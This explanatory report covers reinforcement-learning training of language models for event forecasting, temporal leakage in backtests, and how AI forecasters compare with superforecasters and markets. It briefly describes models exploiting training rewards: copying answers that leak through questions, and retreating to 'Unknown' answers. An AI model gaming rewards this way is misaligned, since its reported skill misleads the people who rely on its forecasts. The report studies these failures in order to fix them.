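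| Study | Model | Training questions | Reward | Background in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 10,000 from Polymarket, then 100,000 machine-written as well | Brier | News headlines |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 machine-written | Logarithmic | News articles |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 machine-written, about 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier | Up to five excerpts from news articles |
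| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 machine-written | Brier | Summary by research agents |

Three of the four studies come from people whose companies sell related services. Benjamin Turtel and most of his co-authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating forecasting data and whose proprietary software generated the 100,000 extra questions in the 2025 study. Mantic's business is forecasting, and it used the training service that Thinking Machines sells. Chandak and colleagues work at research institutes in Tübingen, though Thinking Machines gave them free use of its service. They released their questions, code and models, and Lightning Rod Labs published the training data and model from *Future-as-Label*, so outsiders can check both results.

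### Which score to reward

Under the logarithmic score, a model loses 6.9 points for giving a 99.9% chance to an event that doesn't happen, compared with about 1 under the Brier score. A single such mistake can outweigh most of the training signal from the other questions in a batch. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score and suspects this is why, but gives no figures. However, the Brier score hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.9%. This matters for rare disasters, because a 99.9% chance of no disaster implies a tenth of the risk that a 99% chance does.

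In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of forecasts that all receive the same reward. This is rare with either score, because two forecasts seldom give exactly the same probability. Mantic could therefore use groups of only eight forecasts.

Open-ended questions need a different reward. Chandak and colleagues first adapted the Brier score so that a model that gives probability *q* to its answer earns

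*1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong*

If an answer has a chance *c* of being right and the model reports a confidence of *q = c*, the average reward is *c²*. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for writing "Unknown" with no confidence. Under this reward, the model wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time, and it cannot learn which guesses are good when it doesn't make any.

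Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a right answer. The 5% guess now scores 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. The model still scores best by stating its true confidence, because the extra point does not depend on the stated probability. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no loss in the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's confidence so unreliable that it would have scored better by claiming no confidence in any of its answers.

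### Why dividing by the standard deviation breeds overconfidence

None of the four studies keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation in its final model, and a small example shows why.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and half of the model's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts get a higher reward, and their advantage (their reward minus the mean) is +0.04. If it does not happen, their advantage is −0.16. Their average advantage is therefore 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training moves the model towards the true chance of 70%.

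Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it does not, turns the advantages of the 90% forecasts into +1 and −1. Their average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training now favours the exaggerated forecast. Before the division, an overconfident forecast lost four times as much when the event did not happen as it gained when it did, and the division removes that difference.

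Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that the division in effect weights each outcome by the inverse of the spread of rewards under that outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. For large groups, they derive the probability that training in effect aims at:

*target for an outcome = (true chance / spread of rewards if it happens), scaled so that all the targets add up to 1*

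In the example, the weights are 0.7 / 0.04 = 17.5 for the event and 0.3 / 0.16 = 1.9 against it, which gives a target of 90%. Once the model's forecasts have moved up to 90% and 95%, the same calculation gives 97%, so the error compounds.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true frequency. With the division, the model ended up predicting either 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest probabilities available, in every category. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. The model was on the correct side of 50% equally often in both cases, so a trainer who watched only accuracy would have missed the fault. They found the same pattern with a real language model and data from gene-editing experiments.

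The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues found the problem in forecasts of real events. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. For instance, the model gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" twenty times at a press conference. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, which nearly eliminated these failures.

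Ye and colleagues found that the division also harmed a 106-billion-parameter model, whether the reward was the Brier or the logarithmic score, and that the harm grew during training. In their runs the forecasts became too extreme, though their formula also allows forecasts to become too moderate when a question has several outcomes.

### The order of the questions

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question once, in the order in which the events happened. A model trained this way is rewarded for its forecasts of January's events before it forecasts February's, much like a professional forecaster. They report that repeating the questions leads to severe overfitting, because the model has in effect learned how the events turned out.

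Chandak and colleagues tried training on the data in both chronological and random order and saw no notable difference. Their final training run made five passes through the data. The Thinking Machines recipe uses two passes, and most of the improvement comes in the first.

The type of question may explain part of this disagreement. On a yes-or-no question, a second pass can push the model further towards the answer already rewarded. But on an open-ended question, training can reinforce the right answer only after the model has produced it, so the model may never learn many of the outcomes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Turtel and colleagues give no measurements of the overfitting they saw. A single pass in chronological order is the safer choice for anyone with enough questions, since it avoids the risk of overfitting and captures most of the gain.

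Training may not require many questions with known outcomes. In the Thinking Machines recipe, Qwen3.8-27B improved its Brier score on later events from 0.200 to 0.171 after training on 1,024 questions, and the larger GLM-5.3 improved from 0.205 to 0.153. Both models made more than half of that gain in the first 256 questions, though this fraction is rough because the scores come from 256 validation questions and vary between measurements. Still, it suggests that early training mostly corrects habits, such as giving every contract too high a probability, and that a few hundred outcomes are enough to do this. Further gains may need far more data. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model from Meta's Llama family on subsets of OpenForesight, accuracy and Brier score kept improving as the subsets grew.

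### Research in the prompt and in the training

Background information improves forecasts at least as much as training does. Mantic's model gained 7 points when it trained with the research summaries and the scenario tool, but only 3 without them. Without them, the model never scored as high during training as the untrained model did with them. Chandak and colleagues found that a few excerpts from relevant news articles raised the accuracy of various models by 9% to 18%, and that using more than five excerpts helped little.

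In all four studies, somebody else chose the background information before the model began, and a model trained this way cannot learn to look for information missing from its prompt. Two studies from October 2026 let the model do its own research during training. They use fewer questions than the earlier studies and have the model do more work on each.

Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searches a dated news archive, reads articles and can run calculations before it forecasts. It does this for the same event at several dates, which turns the 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. On 230 later events, the trained model chose the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so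 it isn't comparable with the figures above. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.)

Much of the gain comes from forecasting each event at several dates. With one date per event and the same amount of training, the Brier score reached only 0.668. The difference was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The trainer grades all forecasts of an event against the same outcome, but the model trains on the thin evidence available early as well as the nearly complete evidence of the last few days.

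Ye and colleagues also tested separately how well the model finds evidence and how well it judges that evidence. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. When the same model read the articles found by each of the two, it scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. By this measure, training improved the model's judgement much more than its searching.

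Training on fixed background may make a model worse at forecasting when it has to find its own information. In the same study, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the method of Chandak and colleagues and then let it search for itself. Its Brier score on the Polymarket events was 0.765, worse than before training, although it improved on a second set of questions. It also made fewer searches and other tool calls, 8.3 per forecast instead of 12.4. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but a model that is always given its background plausibly learns little about finding it.

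In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which ran its own searches, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. They selected questions that the crowd had not yet settled and withheld the market price. On 265 later questions, their model scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). The gap is tiny, though they present it as finishing ahead of the frontier, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. The crowd scored 0.189 on the same questions. Comparing the model before and after training gives better evidence that the training worked. The share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly all, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

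### How long a forecast can be

Resolved questions can come only from the period between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. Mantic's training questions span August 2024 to December 2025, so none can require a forecast more than 17 months ahead. Most training forecasts cover much shorter periods, ranging from days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*.

Training a model on five-year forecasts without waiting requires one whose training text ended five years ago, and such a model will be much weaker than current ones. Chandak and colleagues point out that a fixed set of questions also loses value when developers adopt newer models, because the events then fall before the models' cutoffs. The pipeline can write new questions from new articles, but the usable period for each new model starts at its cutoff.

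A model can be trained on questions that have not resolved, however far off their outcomes are, by using the current market price in place of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes training Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters this way, on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. The trained models reportedly beat Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 3.5.

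*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes training on prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. If an event has a true chance of 70%, its outcome counts as either 100% or 0%, which is far from the truth on any one question but right on average over many. A price of 65% is only five points off, but if the crowd underrates all events of that kind, more questions won't correct the error. A model trained on prices learns both what the crowd knows and what it gets wrong. Prices would be most useful as a substitute for outcomes in long-range forecasts, but those are also the forecasts on which the crowd's accuracy takes longest to check.

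## What goes wrong when past events stand in for the future?

A question about a past event can stand in for one about the future only if the forecaster has no information from after the forecast date. Any later information that reaches the forecaster is called temporal leakage. In a backtest (a test on past events), leakage makes the forecaster look better than it is. In training, it rewards the model for using clues that won't be available when it forecasts the future.

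Leakage can come through the material a model reads or through its weights, which may already contain the outcome from earlier training. Xu et al. point out that cleaning the data does not remove what is in the weights. The questions can also reveal their own answers.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Forecasting systems usually search the web for background, and in backtests many developers rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude pages published later. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They limited Google searches to pages dated before each question opened, then had a language model check the 38,879 results for information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one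 gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Many pages keep their original date when their owners update them. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but the site had added a link beside it to news of a December 2023 launch. Missing information can also reveal the answer to a question, as when the question is whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024 and a timeline of their conflict runs to 2025 without mentioning a war.

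El Lahib and colleagues then gave the retrieved pages to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and had it forecast 93 events from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. They picked these questions because Google had returned the answer to each, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Search engines also rank old pages using present-day knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, that returned pages about American politics near the top, including one on how the Electoral College works. The date had no such association until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A filter that inspects pages one at a time can't catch this, because the hint about later events is in a page's high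 rank, and the page itself can be genuine and unedited. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word-matching or with ranking models from the period, though either may find worse material.

Saved copies of the web solve the problem of edited pages. Chandak and colleagues, for example, used an archive of monthly news snapshots. As a further precaution, they used only articles published at least a month before each question resolved.

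### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose that in 2025 a researcher gives a model a question written in 2021, asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the model knows that it is 2025 and that the question has already resolved, it can infer that she died. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. In one published set of questions, all of which had resolved by January 2024, they found one asking whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, so the answer could only be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

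This could badly mislead a model in training. Suppose a trainer has 100 questions about whether different events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year. After two years, about ten of the events will have happened, and the other 90 questions will still be open. If the trainer uses only the resolved questions, every answer will be yes, although only about 40 of the 100 events will happen within the ten years. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This removes the bias but also excludes every question whose deadline hasn't passed.

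Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One question in a published set asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. To test how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on one set of news-based questions with four options each. The model had no background information and could not have known about the events, yet it chose the right answer up to 80% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it was right only 55% of the time.

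Chandak and colleagues found that training on unfiltered questions, many of which contained the answer word for word, made the model worse. Removing the giveaways was enough to make training helpful. They tentatively suggest that the model had learned shortcuts. In training, it could earn a full reward by copying the answer from the question, which it can't do with a real question about the future.

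### Outcomes the model already knows

A backtest also depends on the model's knowledge cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, and these dates do not guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. *OracleProto* (2026), which describes a framework for testing forecasters, makes the same point. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it knew of none. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

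The release date of a model's weights is a safer boundary, because the weights do not change afterwards. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3, which has no official cutoff, and tested it only on events after its release in April 2025. But their training questions begin in January 2024, so Qwen3's earlier training data may already have covered some of those outcomes. They found that the model usually treats 2024 as the future, which suggests that it had learned little about them.

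Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*) found that this check raises false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the older half of the questions. Training legitimately gives a model more information about the period around its cutoff, and that information becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this advantage from leakage, however many questions there are.

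Even a faint memory of an outcome can distort a score considerably. If a memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome, then

*Brier score with leakage = (1 − w)² × Brier score without leakage*

Suppose a model that doesn't know the outcome would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a squared-error penalty of 0.36. If a vague memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the model gives 70% and the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

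Zhang and Stadie directly measured how much a model's forecasting score improves when its training text reveals the outcomes. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. For comparison, training and averaging improved the model's score by 0.025 in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, which used different questions.

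Zhang and Stadie also tested commercial models for leakage, using models with different cutoffs or real-time forecasts as a reference. The only clear sign of leakage was in GPT-5.5, whose advantage over its reference dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models had suspicious raw scores but showed no significant leakage after adjustment for the reference, though the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

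### Did Mantic's training inform its test?

Training a model on forecasting questions can teach it about events that happened after the ones it is tested on. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns in training who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the earlier primary. The training set Mantic describes in its guest post for Thinking Machines raises this concern because it runs to December 2025, well past the second-quarter tournament used as the test. If the training questions are spread evenly from their start in August 2024, more than half date from April 2025 or later.

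The test questions did not appear in training, but related questions could have revealed their answers. For instance, the outcome of a training question about whether a ceasefire will still be in force in September is evidence about whether it broke down in May. The research summary attached to a question from late 2025 may also recount what happened that spring, though the model could learn such facts only indirectly, since this kind of training reinforces the model's own reasoning and not the text of the prompt. The model could also learn how often the events people asked about in 2025 happened, which would help on the test even if it had learned nothing about particular events.

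Mantic's results suggest that its model did not improve mainly by remembering outcomes. Training raised the score by 7 points with the research summaries and scenario tool, but by only 3 without them, and a model that had memorised the events of 2025 would have little need for research. This is not conclusive, because a summary could help the model connect a question with something it had learned. But other studies that kept their training and test periods apart also found that training helped, so most of the 7-point gain is probably real.

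The model's marginal lead over Google's Gemini 3 Pro is much less secure. Mantic compared its model only with models whose cutoffs came before the tournament, so its model had a chance to learn from the rest of 2025 and Gemini did not. The post does not discuss the overlap. Mantic could settle this by training only on questions that resolved before April 2025, or by testing on questions from 2026.

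### One outcome is weak evidence about a probability

Even without leakage, outcomes are noisy labels, because the trainer sees only whether an event happened, not how likely it was. If each event's true chance is 70%, as in the earlier example, it takes about 340 resolved questions to separate a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 80% by two standard errors.

The number rises steeply as the error gets smaller. If the true chance is *q*, a forecaster who reports *q* beats one who is off by *d* by an average of *d*² per question, and this advantage varies with a standard deviation of 2*d*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). Setting the average advantage equal to two standard errors gives

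*questions needed = 16 × q(1 − q) / d²*

Detecting an error of five percentage points instead of ten takes four times as many questions, about 1,340. Detecting an error of one point takes about 33,600.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but one election can decide dozens of them. If the questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed rises from 340 to about 1,850. Correlation also gives forecasters a way to gamble. Before an evenly matched election, a forecaster can assume that one party will win and base every other forecast on that. If the guess is right, this forecaster will probably beat an honest rival who allows for both results. Paleka and colleagues warn that when many models compete, the top one may owe its place to such a bet.

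Some labels are wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that software resolved by searching the web. With 5% errors, events with a 99% chance of happening are recorded as happening only 94% of the time, and a model trained on those records would learn to forecast 94%.

### Training on random answers and on market prices

Amit Levy tested the effect of noisy labels in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy trained a small Qwen model in three ways on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version earned more reward the closer its answer was to the correct one. For the second, Levy replaced each correct answer with a random label, using the answer as a percentage chance, so a problem whose answer was 70 had a 70% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. The third earned rewards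 only for writing its answer in the right format.

After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% of problems right, and the one rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. The model trained on random outcomes averaged 65% over several runs, so training on these noisy labels usually worked less well than training with no information about the answers. Levy concludes that training on known probabilities can be orders of magnitude faster than training on outcomes.

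Known probabilities are certainly better labels, but the experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Levy scored the model on exact answers, and 512 random outcomes contain very little information about whether an answer should be 70 or 71. Levy also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would push a correct answer of 70 towards 100. In a note added later, Levy regrets keeping the division and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcomes.

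Levy also tried to train models on real outcomes, using questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, with old versions of Wikipedia articles as background. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. The division does not obviously explain this failure, since it should make forecasts more extreme. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, but several later studies trained models successfully on real outcomes, so using them can't be the whole problem.

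These failures led Levy to use market prices as labels. When the price equals the true chance, one question is enough to rank the forecaster who says 0.7 above the one who says 0.8. Levy gave the models short news summaries for each of the 512 Polymarket questions and rewarded them for matching the current price. Forecasts were graded on a logarithmic score, where values closer to zero are better. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored −0.62.

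The main weakness is that Levy also tested the models against market prices, so the results show that they learned to imitate the market but not that they became better at predicting events. Some questions required little foresight. One asked whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025, but the news summary dated from October, after the deadline, and the price was already below 1%. The summary wrongly reported that the ceasefire had been broken, and the trained model answered 100%.

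A smaller concern is that eight of the 1,024 summaries Levy prepared contained the market price or something close to it. Four of these were used in the main experiment, and Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, far less than the trained models' lead over Claude. Claude improved more than the trained models did when the summaries were longer, so the trained models' advantage may depend on the summaries being short.

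### Why long forecasts are scarce

The window between a model's training cutoff and the present limits long forecasts far more than short ones. Suppose the cutoff was 21 months ago. Forecasts one month ahead can start at any time in the first 20 months, but forecasts 18 months ahead can start only in the first three. The 18-month forecasts would also cover nearly the same stretch of history, so a few big events could decide many of them. If the developer switches to a model with a cutoff six months later, the window shrinks to 15 months, which is too short for any 18-month forecasts.

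Waiting lengthens the window again, but by then the developer may have moved on to another model. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap between models' cutoffs and their release dates was shrinking, and that new models were coming out faster. Leaving a margin of a few months after a doubtful cutoff shortens the window further. If developers began to update their models continuously, there might be no window.

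Training on the questions in date order prevents later outcomes from leaking into earlier forecasts. But by the time the model reaches December's questions, it has already learned from November's outcomes. As Paleka and colleagues point out, this teaches it to forecast only a short way ahead.

### Checking forecasts against each other

One way to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes is to check whether they are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) asks a model several logically related questions and measures how well its answers fit together. For example, the probability that an event happens by 2027 cannot be higher than the probability that it happens by 2028.

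Researchers can measure how inconsistent a model's forecasts are by calculating the profit an imaginary trader could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning. The trader sells the model a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if the candidate does not win for 50 cents. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The ten-cent profit measures the inconsistency and can be calculated before the election.

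Chandak and colleagues used such checks on questions with deadlines as late as 2028. Their training improved the model's consistency by 44% on measures based on guaranteed profits and by 19% on statistical measures. They report that earlier work found a strong correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy. That correlation could only be measured on questions that had already resolved, so it does not establish that consistency predicts accuracy over several years. Paleka and colleagues have published a set of questions that resolve in 2028, which will allow a longer test.

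Consistency is necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient. A model that is certain the wrong candidate will win can be perfectly consistent if all its other forecasts follow from that. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding bad forecasters than for identifying good ones, and a model rewarded only for consistency could get the highest possible score without learning anything about the world.

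### Models trained only on old text

A more ambitious remedy is to train a model from scratch using only text written before a chosen date. If the text ended in 1990, a researcher could ask for forecasts thirty years ahead and score them immediately. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls an AI stripped of all knowledge of modern events "the dream experimental setup" for testing long-range forecasts.

Zhang and Stadie cite five studies, published between 2021 and 2026, in which researchers avoided leakage by retraining models. In finance, a backtest can make a worthless trading strategy look profitable. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends text collections with strict publication cutoffs for each test period. Later revisions to financial data can also cause leakage. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that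 many databases no longer report the original figures. Training on those databases would give a model tested on 1999 information about problems that investors discovered only later.

Testing a model trained only on old text doesn't measure how well a current model forecasts. Zhang and Stadie reject such models as a clean reference because a model whose cutoff is earlier than every test question is too outdated to compare with the one under test. A model trained on text up to 1990, for example, would have far less to learn from than a modern one. If it forecast the following decades badly, the cause could be the difficulty of long-range forecasting or the weakness of the model.

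Training a model only on old text doesn't remove hindsight from the questions either. If the training text ends in 1990, a researcher today would probably ask the model about the break-up of the Soviet Union, because it happened, and would be less likely to ask about the many upheavals that people feared in 1990 but that never happened. Questions written at the time would avoid this bias, but they would still test the model against only one course of history, in which a few large events decided many of the answers.

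## How well do AI systems now forecast, and over what time spans?

As of late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The strongest evidence comes from live tests, which use questions about events that have not happened yet. These tests avoid the leakage that spoils backtests, but their results take weeks or months to arrive. There are almost no results for forecasts over several years.

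### How a live test works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated sources such as share prices and economic statistics. These cover dates from a week to ten years ahead, but most that have resolved so far are short-range, as the forecasting company Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

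A new system enters a preliminary table once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after ten days. It joins the main table, which also counts market questions, 50 days after submission. The institute chose 50 days because rankings on market questions take about that long to stabilize. Early rankings can be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the human benchmark on the preliminary table, but three had fallen below it by April as more questions resolved. A developer who waited for the main table before each revision could make only about seven revisions a year.

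### Likely parity with superforecasters

The human benchmark on ForecastBench is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value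 of 0.14. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but a high p-value can mean that there were too few questions to detect one. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later ones. To allow for differences in difficulty, the institute compares each forecaster on market questions with the market price:

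*adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price*

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.022. Cassi was the first AI system to score better than the superforecasters on market questions, but the difference of 0.005 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' score runs from −0.035 to −0.002.

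Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts made two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and had hardly updated their forecasts. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. It is less clear which way the age of the human forecasts biases the comparison. People now have better tools than in 2024, but market prices may also have improved, which would make the AI systems' task harder.

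The comparison also favours the humans because it sets a single model against the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. A commenter made this point about an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*. It applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

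### Does anyone beat the market price?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can score well by copying that price. The language model GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined whether entrants add any information to the market price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests at once. The correction is needed because, by Dominus's estimate, about two entries would appear to beat the market by luck even if no entrant had any real advantage.

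Two did, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so there is a case for judging them without the correction. Judged that way, the results are moderate evidence that each has information the market's forecasts lack.

The test compares entrants' forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts are due, which is somewhat harder to beat than the earlier price entrants were shown. The later price has an average Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the earlier one. Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the price entrants were shown, but some may have beaten that price without beating the later one. The institute considers the later price the right reference because systems with search tools can look it up.

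Language models without such tools depend heavily on the price. ForecastBench uses an index on which answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Its baseline models, which do no research, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

### Tournaments against people

Metaculus avoids comparing AI systems, or "bots", with an outdated human benchmark by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect the choice. It then combined the forecasts within each team and compared the two teams.

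A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, on a geometric average. The results for 2024 and 2025 come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, and the latest come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

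| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Roughly −7 to 6, calculated from the p-value of 0.935 |

The large gap in 2025 between AI systems and professional ("Pro") forecasters has nearly closed, though either group could still be several points ahead. The best individual forecasters are still human. When Metaculus ranked all forecasters individually in summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

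In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, people came first and second, and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. In the cup that ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. No results from later cups were available by early December.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that such placings are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters. The cup also rewards entrants whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest, which helps an entrant that can update all its forecasts whenever news arrives. Updating this way is useful in practice, but it is not the same as having better judgement on a given day.

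### Why trading profits are weak evidence

Developers also cite their winnings on prediction markets. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch, another startup, reported a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio there.

People publicise such figures because they are impressive, and few losing traders publicise theirs. In a fair gamble, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is at most about 1 in 55,000, however the gambler places the bets. If a million people each staked $35 to try to reach that sum, about 18 could succeed by luck. Prediction markets have millions of users, but few bet this recklessly. The Preseen founder's success could therefore owe a lot to skill, though the profit alone can't show how much.

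A live test with a fixed set of questions measures forecasting accuracy far better than trading results do, because traders choose which questions to bet on and can profit by reacting to news a few minutes before others or by finding neglected contracts. Even a skilful trader may therefore not be an accurate forecaster in general.

### What produced the gains

Public evidence suggests that most of the improvement in AI forecasters came from better language models and better research systems built around them, and less from training the models on outcomes.

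Better general models explain much of the progress. In the first four Metaculus tournaments, using one of the latest models made the biggest difference to a bot's performance, and simple bots that used one often finished in the top five. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that new models raise a bot's score by about 0.9 points a month.

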